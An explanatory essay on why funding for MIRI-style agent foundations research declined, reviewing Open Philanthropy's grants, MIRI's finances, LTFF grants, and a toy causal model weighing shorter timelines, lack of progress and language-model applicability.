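# Why funding for agent foundations fell: shorter timelines, lack of progress, or language models

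## What agent foundations research is and who paid for it

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a principled formal account of reasoning, decision-making and agency. It is meant as groundwork for alignment, which means getting advanced AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. The field took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that made this research its main focus from 2013. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which is also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy made its last known grant to MIRI in 2020. In 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers.

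### Four problems about an ideal agent

Between about 2014 and 2017, MIRI and Open Philanthropy called the core of the field "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety, described it in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). According to Dewey, the researchers wanted to describe reasoning and decision-making in a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying way". The finished theory would specify an AI system that reasons and acts in pursuit of some goal in the world, whether or not a computer could run it efficiently.

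Dewey thought such a theory might look like an improved AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect agent. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favours the simple ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No machine can run AIXI, and Dewey and the MIRI researchers agreed that it falls short even as an ideal. Dewey's list of HRAD topics has four areas where existing theories fail or are incomplete.

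One is induction, meaning learning from observations, by an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction, in which a hypothesis that takes *n* bits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and is dropped once an observation contradicts it. The full calculation is infinite, so the learner could not exist inside any of the computable worlds it considers, but a real machine is always inside its world. For example, a computer that forecasts the temperature of its own room gives off heat, and more heat when it forecasts more carefully, so a correct forecast has to account for the computer's own heat. Dewey also mentions the problem that other intelligent agents may be simulating the system. Some short programs might contain whole civilisations, whose inhabitants could supply accurate predictions for a while and then a false one to steer the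 learner. MIRI wanted a "benign" set of starting weights, under which this would not work.

Decision theory is the area philosophers will recognise. Suppose that two copies of one program play a game without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, a standard account on which an agent should count only what its own act causes, recommends defecting, since defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). But the copies run the same code on the same input, so they will make the same choice and get either 3 points each or 1 point each. Two causal reasoners therefore get 1 each. Dewey says that an agent's decision can be "logically entangled" with other parts of its environment, as it is here and when somebody else can predict the agent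 accurately. He adds that a good decision theory should not give others a reason to threaten the agent. An agent that always pays up when paying costs less than the threatened harm gives that reason to everyone who can predict it.

The researchers also studied uncertainty about logical facts. Whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7 follows from the definition of π, yet nobody can carry out the calculation. The sensible probability to assign is one in ten, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because it requires an agent to be certain of every logical consequence of its beliefs. The researchers lacked rigorous rules for assigning such probabilities and revising them as the agent computes further. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote in reply to Dewey that his colleagues studied this question because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have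 to handle logical as well as ordinary uncertainty, and they expected to need a broad understanding of how such a system thinks. He said that they were not motivated by a specific accident they foresaw and thought the work would prevent.

The remaining area, reasoning about a more capable successor, is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. A mediocre chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves (if she could, she would play as well as the grandmaster), but she can predict who will win. Similarly, an AI system that designs its own successor has to judge whether the successor will serve the same goal without being able to simulate it. The obvious method is to build a successor that acts only when it has proved an action safe, and then to argue that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out the last step. It shows that a consistent formal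 system of the relevant kind can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. So the system cannot prove, in general, that whatever a successor proves from the same axioms is true.

Dewey wrote that he and his colleagues had put more than 100 hours into stating detailed arguments for why answers to these puzzles would make real AI safer, and had found most of them unpersuasive or unlike what MIRI believed. He fell back on a simple one. The argument was that advanced AI will have a huge impact, and for many plausible systems people will not be able to intervene once the system is capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment, so it would be wise to have that description beforehand. Soares called this a decent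 summary but softened the step about mistakes. He did not think the code had to be free of bugs, and he expected that a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work. He worried about small choices early in the design that make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s about how the C programming language should mark the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes decades later.

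Most other alignment research starts from an existing model. Researchers train a language model on examples of good conduct or on people's ratings of its answers, then try to provoke it into harmful behaviour and measure how often they succeed. Their findings apply to that model and perhaps to others built in a similar way. Dewey's preferred alternative to agent foundations in 2017 also relied on training. He wanted researchers to train AI systems directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval, and to check with people when a situation is unfamiliar. A result in agent foundations is typically a definition or a theorem about an idealised agent, and it holds however engineers build their systems. It is more general than findings about particular models, but it helps only if someone can connect the idealised agent to a real system. Much of the later argument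 about funding is about this connection, usually called applicability, meaning whether a theory describes the kind of AI system that people actually build.

### Who decides and who pays

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), so its known decisions about MIRI were made under the old name. It is mainly an adviser. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and various legally separate entities award them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The money has most often come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to an older copy of Good Ventures' *How do we decide what to fund?*, the foundation had no full-time staff, and in 2023 it paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendations and around $4 million on grants in other areas that interested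 it.

The couple also help oversee how their money is given away. Tuna chairs both of the boards that govern Coefficient Giving's staff, and Moskovitz sits on both. A grant can therefore fail because the staff think poorly of the work or because the couple would rather not fund it, and an outsider who sees only that the grants have stopped cannot tell which happened.

The arrangement matters so much because there are few other funders. Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, and that organisations eligible for this money often got 80% of their funding from it. He also gave "most agent foundations work" as an example of what Open Philanthropy had placed below its funding bar, the expected value a project must reach before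 a funder will pay for it. These figures are one well-informed person's estimates. Todd had just served as a recommender for a rival funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and was writing to encourage other donors to fill the gaps.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process financed mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a more mechanical way of separating advice from payment. A panel of recommenders (twelve people in 2025) reads the applications. For each one, a recommender enters a curve that shows how much good further money would do as the grant grows. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders to show how far he wants to defer to each. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money, the participants discuss and adjust their numbers, and Tallinn makes the final changes and pays.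 Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, some of it for agent foundations projects. SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

There is some overlap between SFF's panel and the people it assesses, which is hard to avoid in so small a field. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both recommenders in 2025, on the main track of three. MIRI received a recommendation in that round, but nearly all of the money came from recommenders on a different track. Because of this overlap, SFF's choices reflect the views of people with inside knowledge of agent foundations more than Open Philanthropy's do.

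The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked on a smaller scale. Donors paid into a common pot, and a team of managers, who were volunteers at the time of a public question session with the fund, recommended grants. Many grants went to individuals, so a theorist without an institute could apply. EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism programme that hosted the LTFF, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000, and the total is about what SFF recommended in 2025 alone. The LTFF closed in 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers had decided to step back, and that about a quarter of the remaining money would seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, while they directed the rest themselves.

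### Three explanations and two decisions

The term "transformative AI" in the successor's name recurs throughout the dispute. It means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's timelines are their estimate of how long it will take for such AI, or AI that meets a similar threshold, to arrive. Someone who expects it within a few years has short timelines.

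People who have followed the decline in funding for agent foundations offer three main explanations. The timelines explanation is that transformative AI came to seem too close for slow theoretical research to produce useful results in time. The progress explanation is that funders and some of the researchers concluded that the work had produced too little for the years and money spent on it. The applicability explanation is that deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) and then language models came to look like the way advanced AI would be built, and a theory of ideal agents no longer seemed to describe the systems that would result.

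These explanations have to account for two separate decisions. Open Philanthropy made no further grants to MIRI after 2020, as far as published information shows, and MIRI itself stopped housing an agent foundations team in 2024. An outside funder compares a grant with everything else the same money could buy, and it can end its support by not renewing the grant, without giving a reason. An institute that closes its own team is deciding how to use its staff, its leaders' attention and its reputation, and it may close the team even when it could afford to keep it. The two decisions may have had different causes, so evidence about MIRI's reasons in 2024 is at best indirect evidence about Open Philanthropy's in 2020.

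## The grant record from 2016 to 2026

A decline in funding for agent foundations can mean that donors spend fewer dollars on it, that it gets a smaller share of a growing total, or that fewer people have salaried jobs working on it. Any of these can happen without the others. A field's share falls if its funding stays flat while the total grows, and a field can lose its only institute while donors keep funding individual researchers. The published grants and accounts clearly show that jobs were lost. They also leave little doubt that the share shrank, though they do not allow a precise figure. The evidence is weakest on dollars, because MIRI's accounts have no separate line for agent foundations.

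### Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to MIRI, totaling $14.6 million. The grants were for general support, so MIRI could decide how to spend the money.

| Award | Amount | Length | Yearly value | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year (see below) | $0.50 million | Open Philanthropy staff |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | $1.25 million | Open Philanthropy staff |
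| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | $1.33 million | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | $3.85 million | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |

Open Philanthropy gave no term for the 2016 grant, but it said there was a "strong chance" of renewal the next year, so the table lists it as one year of funding. Open Philanthropy had considered a much larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, when MIRI's budget was about $2 million a year. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but Open Philanthropy decided against it because of strong reservations about the research. In 2017, after an outside expert had praised one of MIRI's results, Open Philanthropy increased its support and said it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

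The 2019 grant added to the 2017 grant, and the two together were worth about $2.6 million in 2019. The total in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* includes an addition made that November. MIRI spent $6.05 million that year, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, so Open Philanthropy paid for a little over 40% of its spending.

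For the last two grants, Open Philanthropy began basing the amount on the combined judgments of a committee, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of it. In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had in earlier write-ups. The yearly value nearly tripled between these two grants, but that is weak evidence that the staff thought better of agent foundations, because the committee members may have been keener than the staff and MIRI had also become much larger, with higher expenses.

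MIRI used a higher figure for Open Philanthropy's support. When it announced the 2020 grant, it added the $7.70 million to about $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant and divided by two, which gave $4.38 million a year. MIRI called this roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. It actually spent $7.7 million in 2020 and $6.8 million in 2021, so Open Philanthropy's money came to about 60% of actual spending too. The higher figure is more useful for judging what MIRI lost when the grants stopped.

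Good Ventures, the usual source, provided most of the 2020 grant. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists its share as $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy had planned to get the other $1.46 million from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but it later dropped the partnership with him and other funders made up the difference.

There is no sign of a later grant. A 2025 copy of Open Philanthropy's page on the 2019 grant links to other grants to MIRI, including $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety, and the latest is from 2020. That is weak evidence, since the links are incomplete and leave out the 2016 grant. MIRI's income is better evidence. Its donations and grants from all sources came to $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. Those totals could include a small grant, but not one as large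 as the 2020 grant.

### How much of the money paid for theory

The grants in the table rose from half a million dollars a year to almost four million and then stopped, but they don't measure support for agent foundations alone, because they went to MIRI, which also did other work. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second research agenda, on safe systems developed from the machine learning of the day. From 2017 its main effort went into another programme, which relied heavily on engineering. Open Philanthropy noted in 2017 that MIRI would spend the grant mostly on researchers, research engineers and support staff. In 2019 the planned activities included a summer fellowship, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

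MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020. Much of the increase must have gone to work other than agent foundations, but how much is unknown. As an illustration, suppose MIRI spent as much on theorists in 2020 as the whole institute spent in 2016, when agent foundations was its primary focus. That is $1.76 million, or 23% of the 2020 budget. On that assumption, about $1 million of Open Philanthropy's $4.38 million a year paid for theory, though the real figure might be half or twice that. Estimating that the field lost $4 million a year when Open Philanthropy stopped assumes that MIRI worked only on agent foundations.

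### MIRI's other income and its reserves

MIRI's tax filings give its income, spending and net assets for each year to 2024, and its audited accounts supply 2025.

| Year | Donations and grants received | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.3 million | $1.8 million | $3.1 million |
| 2017 | $5.8 million | $2.1 million | $7.6 million |
| 2018 | $5.5 million | $3.7 million | $8.9 million |
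| 2019 | $4.5 million | $6.1 million | $8.6 million |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |
| 2025 | $2.3 million | $7.7 million | $12.4 million |

The 2020 grant was larger than the total donations and grants MIRI recorded that year, so MIRI must have recorded some of it in 2021. But most of the 2021 spike came from two gifts of cryptocurrency, which MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced in May. An anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.59 million. Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum blockchain, gave ether worth $4.38 million (coincidentally the same as MIRI's figure for Open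 Philanthropy's yearly support). The two gifts made up more than three quarters of the year's donations and were larger than Open Philanthropy's four grants combined.

The investor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5.59 million became available only in 2025, so MIRI's total reserves overstate what it could spend at any time. MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), which cover 2024, show that donors had restricted $9.0 million of the $19.7 million it held at the end of 2023. The unrestricted $10.7 million would have covered about a year and a half of spending at the 2023 rate, even without the $2.5 million of the gift that became available in 2024. MIRI could therefore have afforded to keep a handful of theorists when it closed the team that year.

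The gifts also make Open Philanthropy's decision harder to interpret. When the two-year grant from 2020 ended, MIRI had net assets equal to more than five years of spending at the 2022 rate. A funder has less reason to give to an institute in that position, whatever it thinks of the research. MIRI also may not have applied for a renewal, and neither side seems to have said publicly whether it did. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. At the end of 2024, it explained that it had not needed one because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research while it reconsidered its strategy.

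MIRI's total income is a poor guide to what donors thought of agent foundations because it depends so much on cryptocurrency prices. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) blames a weak market for part of MIRI's shortfall. That fundraiser aimed for $6 million and brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. By then MIRI had given up its agent foundations team and was working mainly on communications and policy, so hardly any of this income can count as support for the theory.

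### Grants to individual theorists

For the years after 2020, the LTFF's records are the best place to look for money that went specifically to theory, because the fund supported individuals and published a line about each project. Here, a grant counts as theory if the fund's description mentions agent foundations, agency, decision theory, or a formal theory of how an agent learns, optimises or forms concepts. Grants for alignment in general or for studying the insides of trained networks do not count.

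Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Thirteen of the grants on the fund's published list for this period pass the test, totaling about $496,000, or 4% of the money. The largest was $180,000 to John Wentworth for a year's work on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. Vanessa Kosoy received $100,000 for two years on her learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of learning agents that could support claims about alignment. Daniel Herrmann got $64,000 to free him from teaching during a doctorate on embedded agency, the problem of agents inside the world they reason about. Tamsin Leake got $30,000 for six months on formal alignment and agent foundations. Most of the rest were under $25,000, and one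 was for a retreat.

A looser rule adds seven doubtful cases, including a project on corrigibility (whether an AI system will accept correction) and another on the limits of predictability, for a total of 20 grants and about $745,000, or 6%. The list may also be missing some theory, because 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

The strict count comes to about $370,000 a year. If Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI paid for about $1 million of theory a year, as in the illustration above, the LTFF was replacing a little over a third of that. The comparison is rough because the LTFF was already funding some of this work. It gave Kosoy a similar amount in late 2020, and it gave MIRI $100,000 in the same year as Open Philanthropy's last grant.

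About 45% of the LTFF's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy was still helping to pay theorists after its last known grant to MIRI, though other people were choosing them. The LTFF also received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF, according to *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. Adding up the totals of all three funders therefore counts some dollars more than once.

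SFF's own support for theorists is harder to measure because it gives mainly to organisations, which brings back the problem of general support. For example, the $1.6 million match for MIRI went to an institute that had worked on agent foundations for a decade, but it came after the theorists had left. The total of SFF's 2025 round does not show how much went to agent foundations projects, and there is no good basis for an estimate without a count of individual grants like the one above.

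The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, after a fall in the money available for projects concerned with the long-term future. This was just after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to such work. By the fund's own ratings, 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have missed the new bar. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the bar rose several more times, peaked around September 2023 and then returned to about its early 2023 level. The fund paid out $5.36 million in those eleven months, or about $0.49 million a month, down from $0.76 million a month in the period before. It accepted 19% of applications, down from 37%. Zhang and colleagues did not sort the grants by topic, so theory may have done better or worse than the rest.

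### Jobs and shares

A stipend from the LTFF is a poor substitute for a post at an institute. The fund usually started from about 70% of what the person might earn in industry when setting a stipend, and it provided no health insurance, office or administrative help. Several of the theory grants lasted six months or less. Kosoy's grant covered half of her stipend, and MIRI paid the other half.

MIRI kept paying theorists for some time after Open Philanthropy stopped funding MIRI. Its tax filing for 2024 lists Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski among its best-paid employees, both of whom had contributed to work that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. The agent foundations team left in the summer of 2024. MIRI's spending on research fell from $5.1 million in 2023 to $3.2 million in 2024, and MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 put it at $1.8 million, while spending on outreach had risen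 from under $1 million to $3.8 million. The remaining research spending does not go to agent foundations and probably includes the institute's technical work on AI governance. The 2025 accounts still describe MIRI's activity as the study of the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

The field around the theorists meanwhile grew a great deal. In 2016 Open Philanthropy justified a grant to MIRI partly on the ground that few people or organisations worked full-time on risks from advanced AI. By early 2023 the LTFF alone was receiving 90 applications a month, up from 35 in late 2021, though not all of them concerned AI. SFF's 2025 round was more than twice the size of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI combined. If theorists had received in 2025 exactly what MIRI spent in 2016, that would have been about 5% of the round, and SFF is by far the smaller of the two big philanthropic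 funders. Recent government money for alignment theory would raise the figure somewhat. Even so, theory's share of funding must have fallen steeply unless the amount it received grew many times over, and the grants and accounts show no sign of such growth.

EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks too few organisations are ready to use it. The Transformative AI Fund, which Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* dates to August 2026, is explicitly based on that expectation. Its stated focus is technical AI safety and governance, which could include theory but does not single it out.

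### The order of events

The end of Open Philanthropy's support is hard to date because nobody announced it. The 2020 grant covered two years, so renewal would have come up around the start of 2022, though the staff could have decided against it at any time after February 2020. Events after early 2022 can help explain why the grants never resumed, but not why they lapsed.

Three events in those two years could have made a renewal less attractive. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, the language model that convinced many people that larger networks would keep improving. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, and it became rich in May 2021. The dates rule out some simpler explanations, but they cannot separate the effects of these three events.

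| Date | Event | What the date rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $500,000 and declines to give $1.5 million a year | That the funder's doubts began with language models |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives $3.75 million over three years | That those doubts were enough by themselves to end its support |
| February 2020 | Open Philanthropy gives $7.70 million over two years | That it had already given up on MIRI, or that GPT-3 influenced its last grant |
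| Late 2020 | MIRI begins to scale back alignment research | That a lapse in Open Philanthropy's payments forced the cutback, since the grant had another year to run |
| May 2021 | MIRI announces $20 million in cryptocurrency gifts | That MIRI ran short of money in the next few years |
| Early 2022 | The two-year grant ends and no renewal follows | That ChatGPT or the collapse of FTX (both November 2022), or Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024, caused the lapse |
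| January 2022 to April 2023 | The LTFF makes at least 13 grants for theory | That every funder abandoned theorists when Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI stopped |
| June 2024 | MIRI's agent foundations team leaves | That the team closed as soon as Open Philanthropy's money ran out, since more than two years had passed |
| Early 2026 | Moskovitz gives MIRI $10 million | That he was unwilling to fund MIRI whatever it worked on |

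## What it takes for one reason to be the main cause

The dates are consistent with all three explanations, and one funder could easily have held all three reasons at once. Calling one of them the main cause requires explaining how the reasons combine into a decision and what the funder would have decided without each one. A small model with invented numbers helps with both, though there is no sign that any funder used it.

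### The chance that a grant proves useful

A grant for agent foundations helps to make advanced AI safe only if three things go well:

- **Applicability (A).** The theory fits the kind of AI that people actually build.
- **Time (M).** The theory matures before that AI arrives.
- **Soundness (S).** The research succeeds if the researchers have enough time.

The chance that the grant proves useful is A × M × S, and the funder makes the grant if this product exceeds the funding bar. (A real bar also depends on the grant's cost and on how much good a finished theory would do, but the model holds those fixed.) The applicability explanation for the decline is that A fell, the timelines explanation is that M fell, and the progress explanation is that S fell.

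Suppose a funder first puts A at 0.5, M at 0.6 and S at 0.5, which gives a product of 0.15. Some years later the funder puts A at 0.2, M at 0.3 and S at 0.4, and the product is 0.024, less than a sixth of the original.

If we measure each factor's share of the fall by subtraction, the result depends on the order in which the factors fall. If A falls before the other two, the product drops from 0.15 to 0.06, a loss of 0.09. If A falls after them, the product drops from 0.06 to 0.024, a loss of only 0.036. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn the product into a sum. A fell by a factor of 2.5, M by a factor of 2 and S by a factor of 1.25, and the natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92, 0.69 and 0.22. They add up to 1.83, so A accounts for about 50% of the change, M for 38% and S for 12%.

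On this accounting, applicability looks like the main cause, but it explains only why a probability fell, not why a funding decision changed from yes to no.

### Removing one reason at a time

A but-for cause, a common idea in law, is a factor without which the outcome would not have happened. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who had fired people for being gay or transgender, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that courts applying the test must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

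If the funding bar in the example is 0.05, restoring A to 0.5 while leaving M and S at their new, lower values gives 0.06, which is enough for the grant to be funded again. Restoring only M gives 0.048 and restoring only S gives 0.03. Both fall short, so applicability is the only but-for cause. If the bar is 0.045, restoring only M is also enough, so shorter timelines are a but-for cause too. Opinions of the theory are the same in both cases. The bars differ by half a percentage point, which is probably finer than any funder can estimate.

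| Funding bar | Which falls are enough to end the grant | Restoring which single factor brings it back | Credit to A, M and S by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | Only all three together | A, M or S | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.045 | A and M together | A or M | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 0.05 | A together with M or S | A | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 0.08 | A alone, or M alone | None | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

At a bar of 0.028, soundness is as much a but-for cause as applicability, although it accounts for only 12% of the fall in the product. Gorsuch gives the example of a collision that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal, where each mistake is a but-for cause. He adds that Congress could have set a harder test by writing "solely" or "primarily because of" into the law. The dispute over agent foundations is about the harder test, so showing that the grants would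 have continued without shorter timelines is not enough to show that timelines mattered most.

At 0.08 the but-for test fails. A's fall and M's fall would each have ended the grant alone, so restoring only one makes no difference, and the test identifies no cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* covers the classic example, in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Judges refuse to conclude that neither fire caused the damage. One repair is to count a factor as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. On that test A and M both count as causes at 0.08, and S does not.

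The last column of the table uses another fix, Shapley values. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that measuring someone's impact by comparing the world with and without them gives strange results when several people contribute, and prefers this way of sharing out credit. The method considers the three falls arriving one after another in each of the six possible orders, and each time credits the fall that ends the grant. At a bar of 0.05, that is A's fall in four of the six orders. The method always gives an answer, even at a bar of 0.08, but the answer still changes with the bar.

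A rise in the bar can also end a grant by itself. If the bar stood at 0.02, the example's product of 0.024 would clear it, so the grant would survive the falls in all three factors. If the bar then rose to 0.05, the grant would end although nobody had changed their mind about the theory. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, recalled that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to lead, had announced in November 2022 that it would have to raise its bar for projects concerned with the long-term future, because more projects were competing for the money and Meta's share price, on which much of Moskovitz's fortune depended, had fallen. He warned that some "grants that we would've made before might no longer be made".

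MIRI's grant had lapsed before that change, so the change did not cause the lapse. It could still help to explain why nobody restored the funding.

### Why the factors move together

So far each factor has varied independently, which is the least realistic part of the model. New methods take years to invent and scale up, so if transformative AI arrives within ten years, it will probably come from methods researchers already use. An advance that makes AI look more like an ideal agent will probably not happen in time. A nearer date therefore lowers A as well as directly lowering M.

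People on both sides linked short timelines with deep learning early on. Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed in 2016 that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In the discussion under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a colleague of Soares explained that MIRI's newer machine learning agenda was based on a pessimistic scenario, in which there might be little time left and AI systems would not be much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

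A second invented example shows how this confuses the accounting. A grantmaker thinks that if transformative AI arrives early, the theory has a 0.1 chance of fitting and a 0.2 chance of being ready. If it arrives late, the chances are 0.6 and 0.8. S is 0.5 in both cases. At first she gives the early arrival a probability of 20%, so the overall chance of a useful grant is 0.194. Later she raises that probability to 70%, and the overall chance drops to 0.079.

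She has changed only her belief about the date. Yet her average A has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 and her average M from 0.68 to 0.38, and on the logarithmic split, applicability now accounts for 54% of the fall. If an outsider asked for her view of the theory, she could truthfully say that it had become half as likely to apply. Multiplying the averages gives her 0.0475, well under the correct 0.079, because the theory tends to be ready in the same futures in which it applies. With a bar of 0.05, she would wrongly turn down the grant.

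Considering each scenario separately is safer. For deciding when to spend money on making AI go better, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly recommends estimating the probability of each scenario and the impact of a strategy within it before combining these estimates.

The expected date can also depend on the expected methods. A strikingly capable language model is evidence both that deep learning will lead to advanced AI and that advanced AI is close. If GPT-3 changed a funder's mind in 2020, it could have lowered A and M at the same time. "Shorter timelines" and "language models" would then describe two effects of one event, and there would be little point in arguing about which did more.

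This makes the but-for test vague as well as sensitive to the bar. The Stanford entry describes someone who negligently destroys a life preserver before a sailor drowns for lack of one. To work out what would have happened otherwise, we have to choose whether the life preserver would have been intact or destroyed by heavy seas anyway. Similarly, "if timelines had not shortened" could mean that GPT-3 was a disappointment and A stayed high too, or that GPT-3 impressed everyone but they still expected decades of further work. The grants might survive in the first case and lapse in the second. Anyone who claims that timelines were the main cause needs to choose between these cases, and the second is the fairer test because it changes the expected date and little else.

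Soundness and time are also linked. If researchers have produced little in five years, a funder will probably doubt that they can succeed and expect the work to take longer, so S and M both fall.

### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can observe a funder's A, M or S directly. The explanations do lead to different expectations about things that people outside can see.

| Explanation | When funding should fall | Which research should lose money | What should bring funding back |
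|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines (M falls) | After the funder comes to expect transformative AI sooner | All slow research, including slow research on neural networks | Later expected dates, or a way to finish the research faster |
| Progress (S falls) | After a review of the results, or when a grant is up for renewal, whatever the news about AI | Groups with weak results, while theorists with better results keep their money | An impressive result, or praise from a trusted expert |
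| Applicability (A falls) | After the funder becomes convinced that deep learning will produce advanced AI | Theories of idealised agents, fast or slow, while theories of trained networks keep their money | A demonstration that the theory describes trained networks, or a stall in deep learning |
| Higher bar (the product stays the same) | After the funder's wealth falls or better uses for the money appear | Every marginal project, in AI safety and outside it | More money, or fewer competing projects |

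The predictions about dates are the weakest of these, because the events that should lower A and M mostly happen at the same time. Predictions about which research loses money are more useful, because the explanations predict different outcomes for some projects. Suppose a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn needs twenty years of work. It should lose its funding along with agent foundations if the funder was responding to shorter timelines, but keep it if the funder was concerned about applicability. A six-month project on decision theory should keep its funding in the first case and lose it in the second. If both projects kept their funding while MIRI lost its grant, the more likely reason would be something about MIRI, such as its results or its bank balance.

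People now debate the prediction about finishing faster. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that people working on agent foundations or decision theory could hand an incomplete theory to AI systems once these can do research well, and that the systems would be easier to direct if humans had already clarified the problem. On this view, M depends on how much of the work AI systems can take over as well as on the date, so a funder who agreed with him could shorten their timelines a lot without lowering M much. A commenter replied that short timelines still make such research less useful, probably by a factor of 10, partly because it takes time away from work with immediate uses. In the first example, cutting M alone by a factor of 10 lowers the product from 0.15 to 0.015, below every bar in the table. So the two could agree on the date and still disagree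 about whether timelines alone could have ended the funding.

### How much a stated reason proves

Funders and researchers have sometimes said why they acted, and their statements are evidence. A statement is stronger evidence if the person would have been unlikely to make it had the real reason been something else.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder who stops because of timelines would cite timelines publicly 60% of the time. A funder who stops because of poor results might cite timelines 30% of the time, since that is kinder than calling the work weak. The odds that a funder who cites timelines stopped because of them are then only two to one, or 67%, if the two reasons seemed equally likely beforehand. An unflattering reason is stronger evidence. If funders who stopped because of poor results said so 30% of the time, and funders who stopped because of timelines blamed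 poor results only 3% of the time, the odds that a funder who cites poor results stopped because of them would be ten to one, or 91%.

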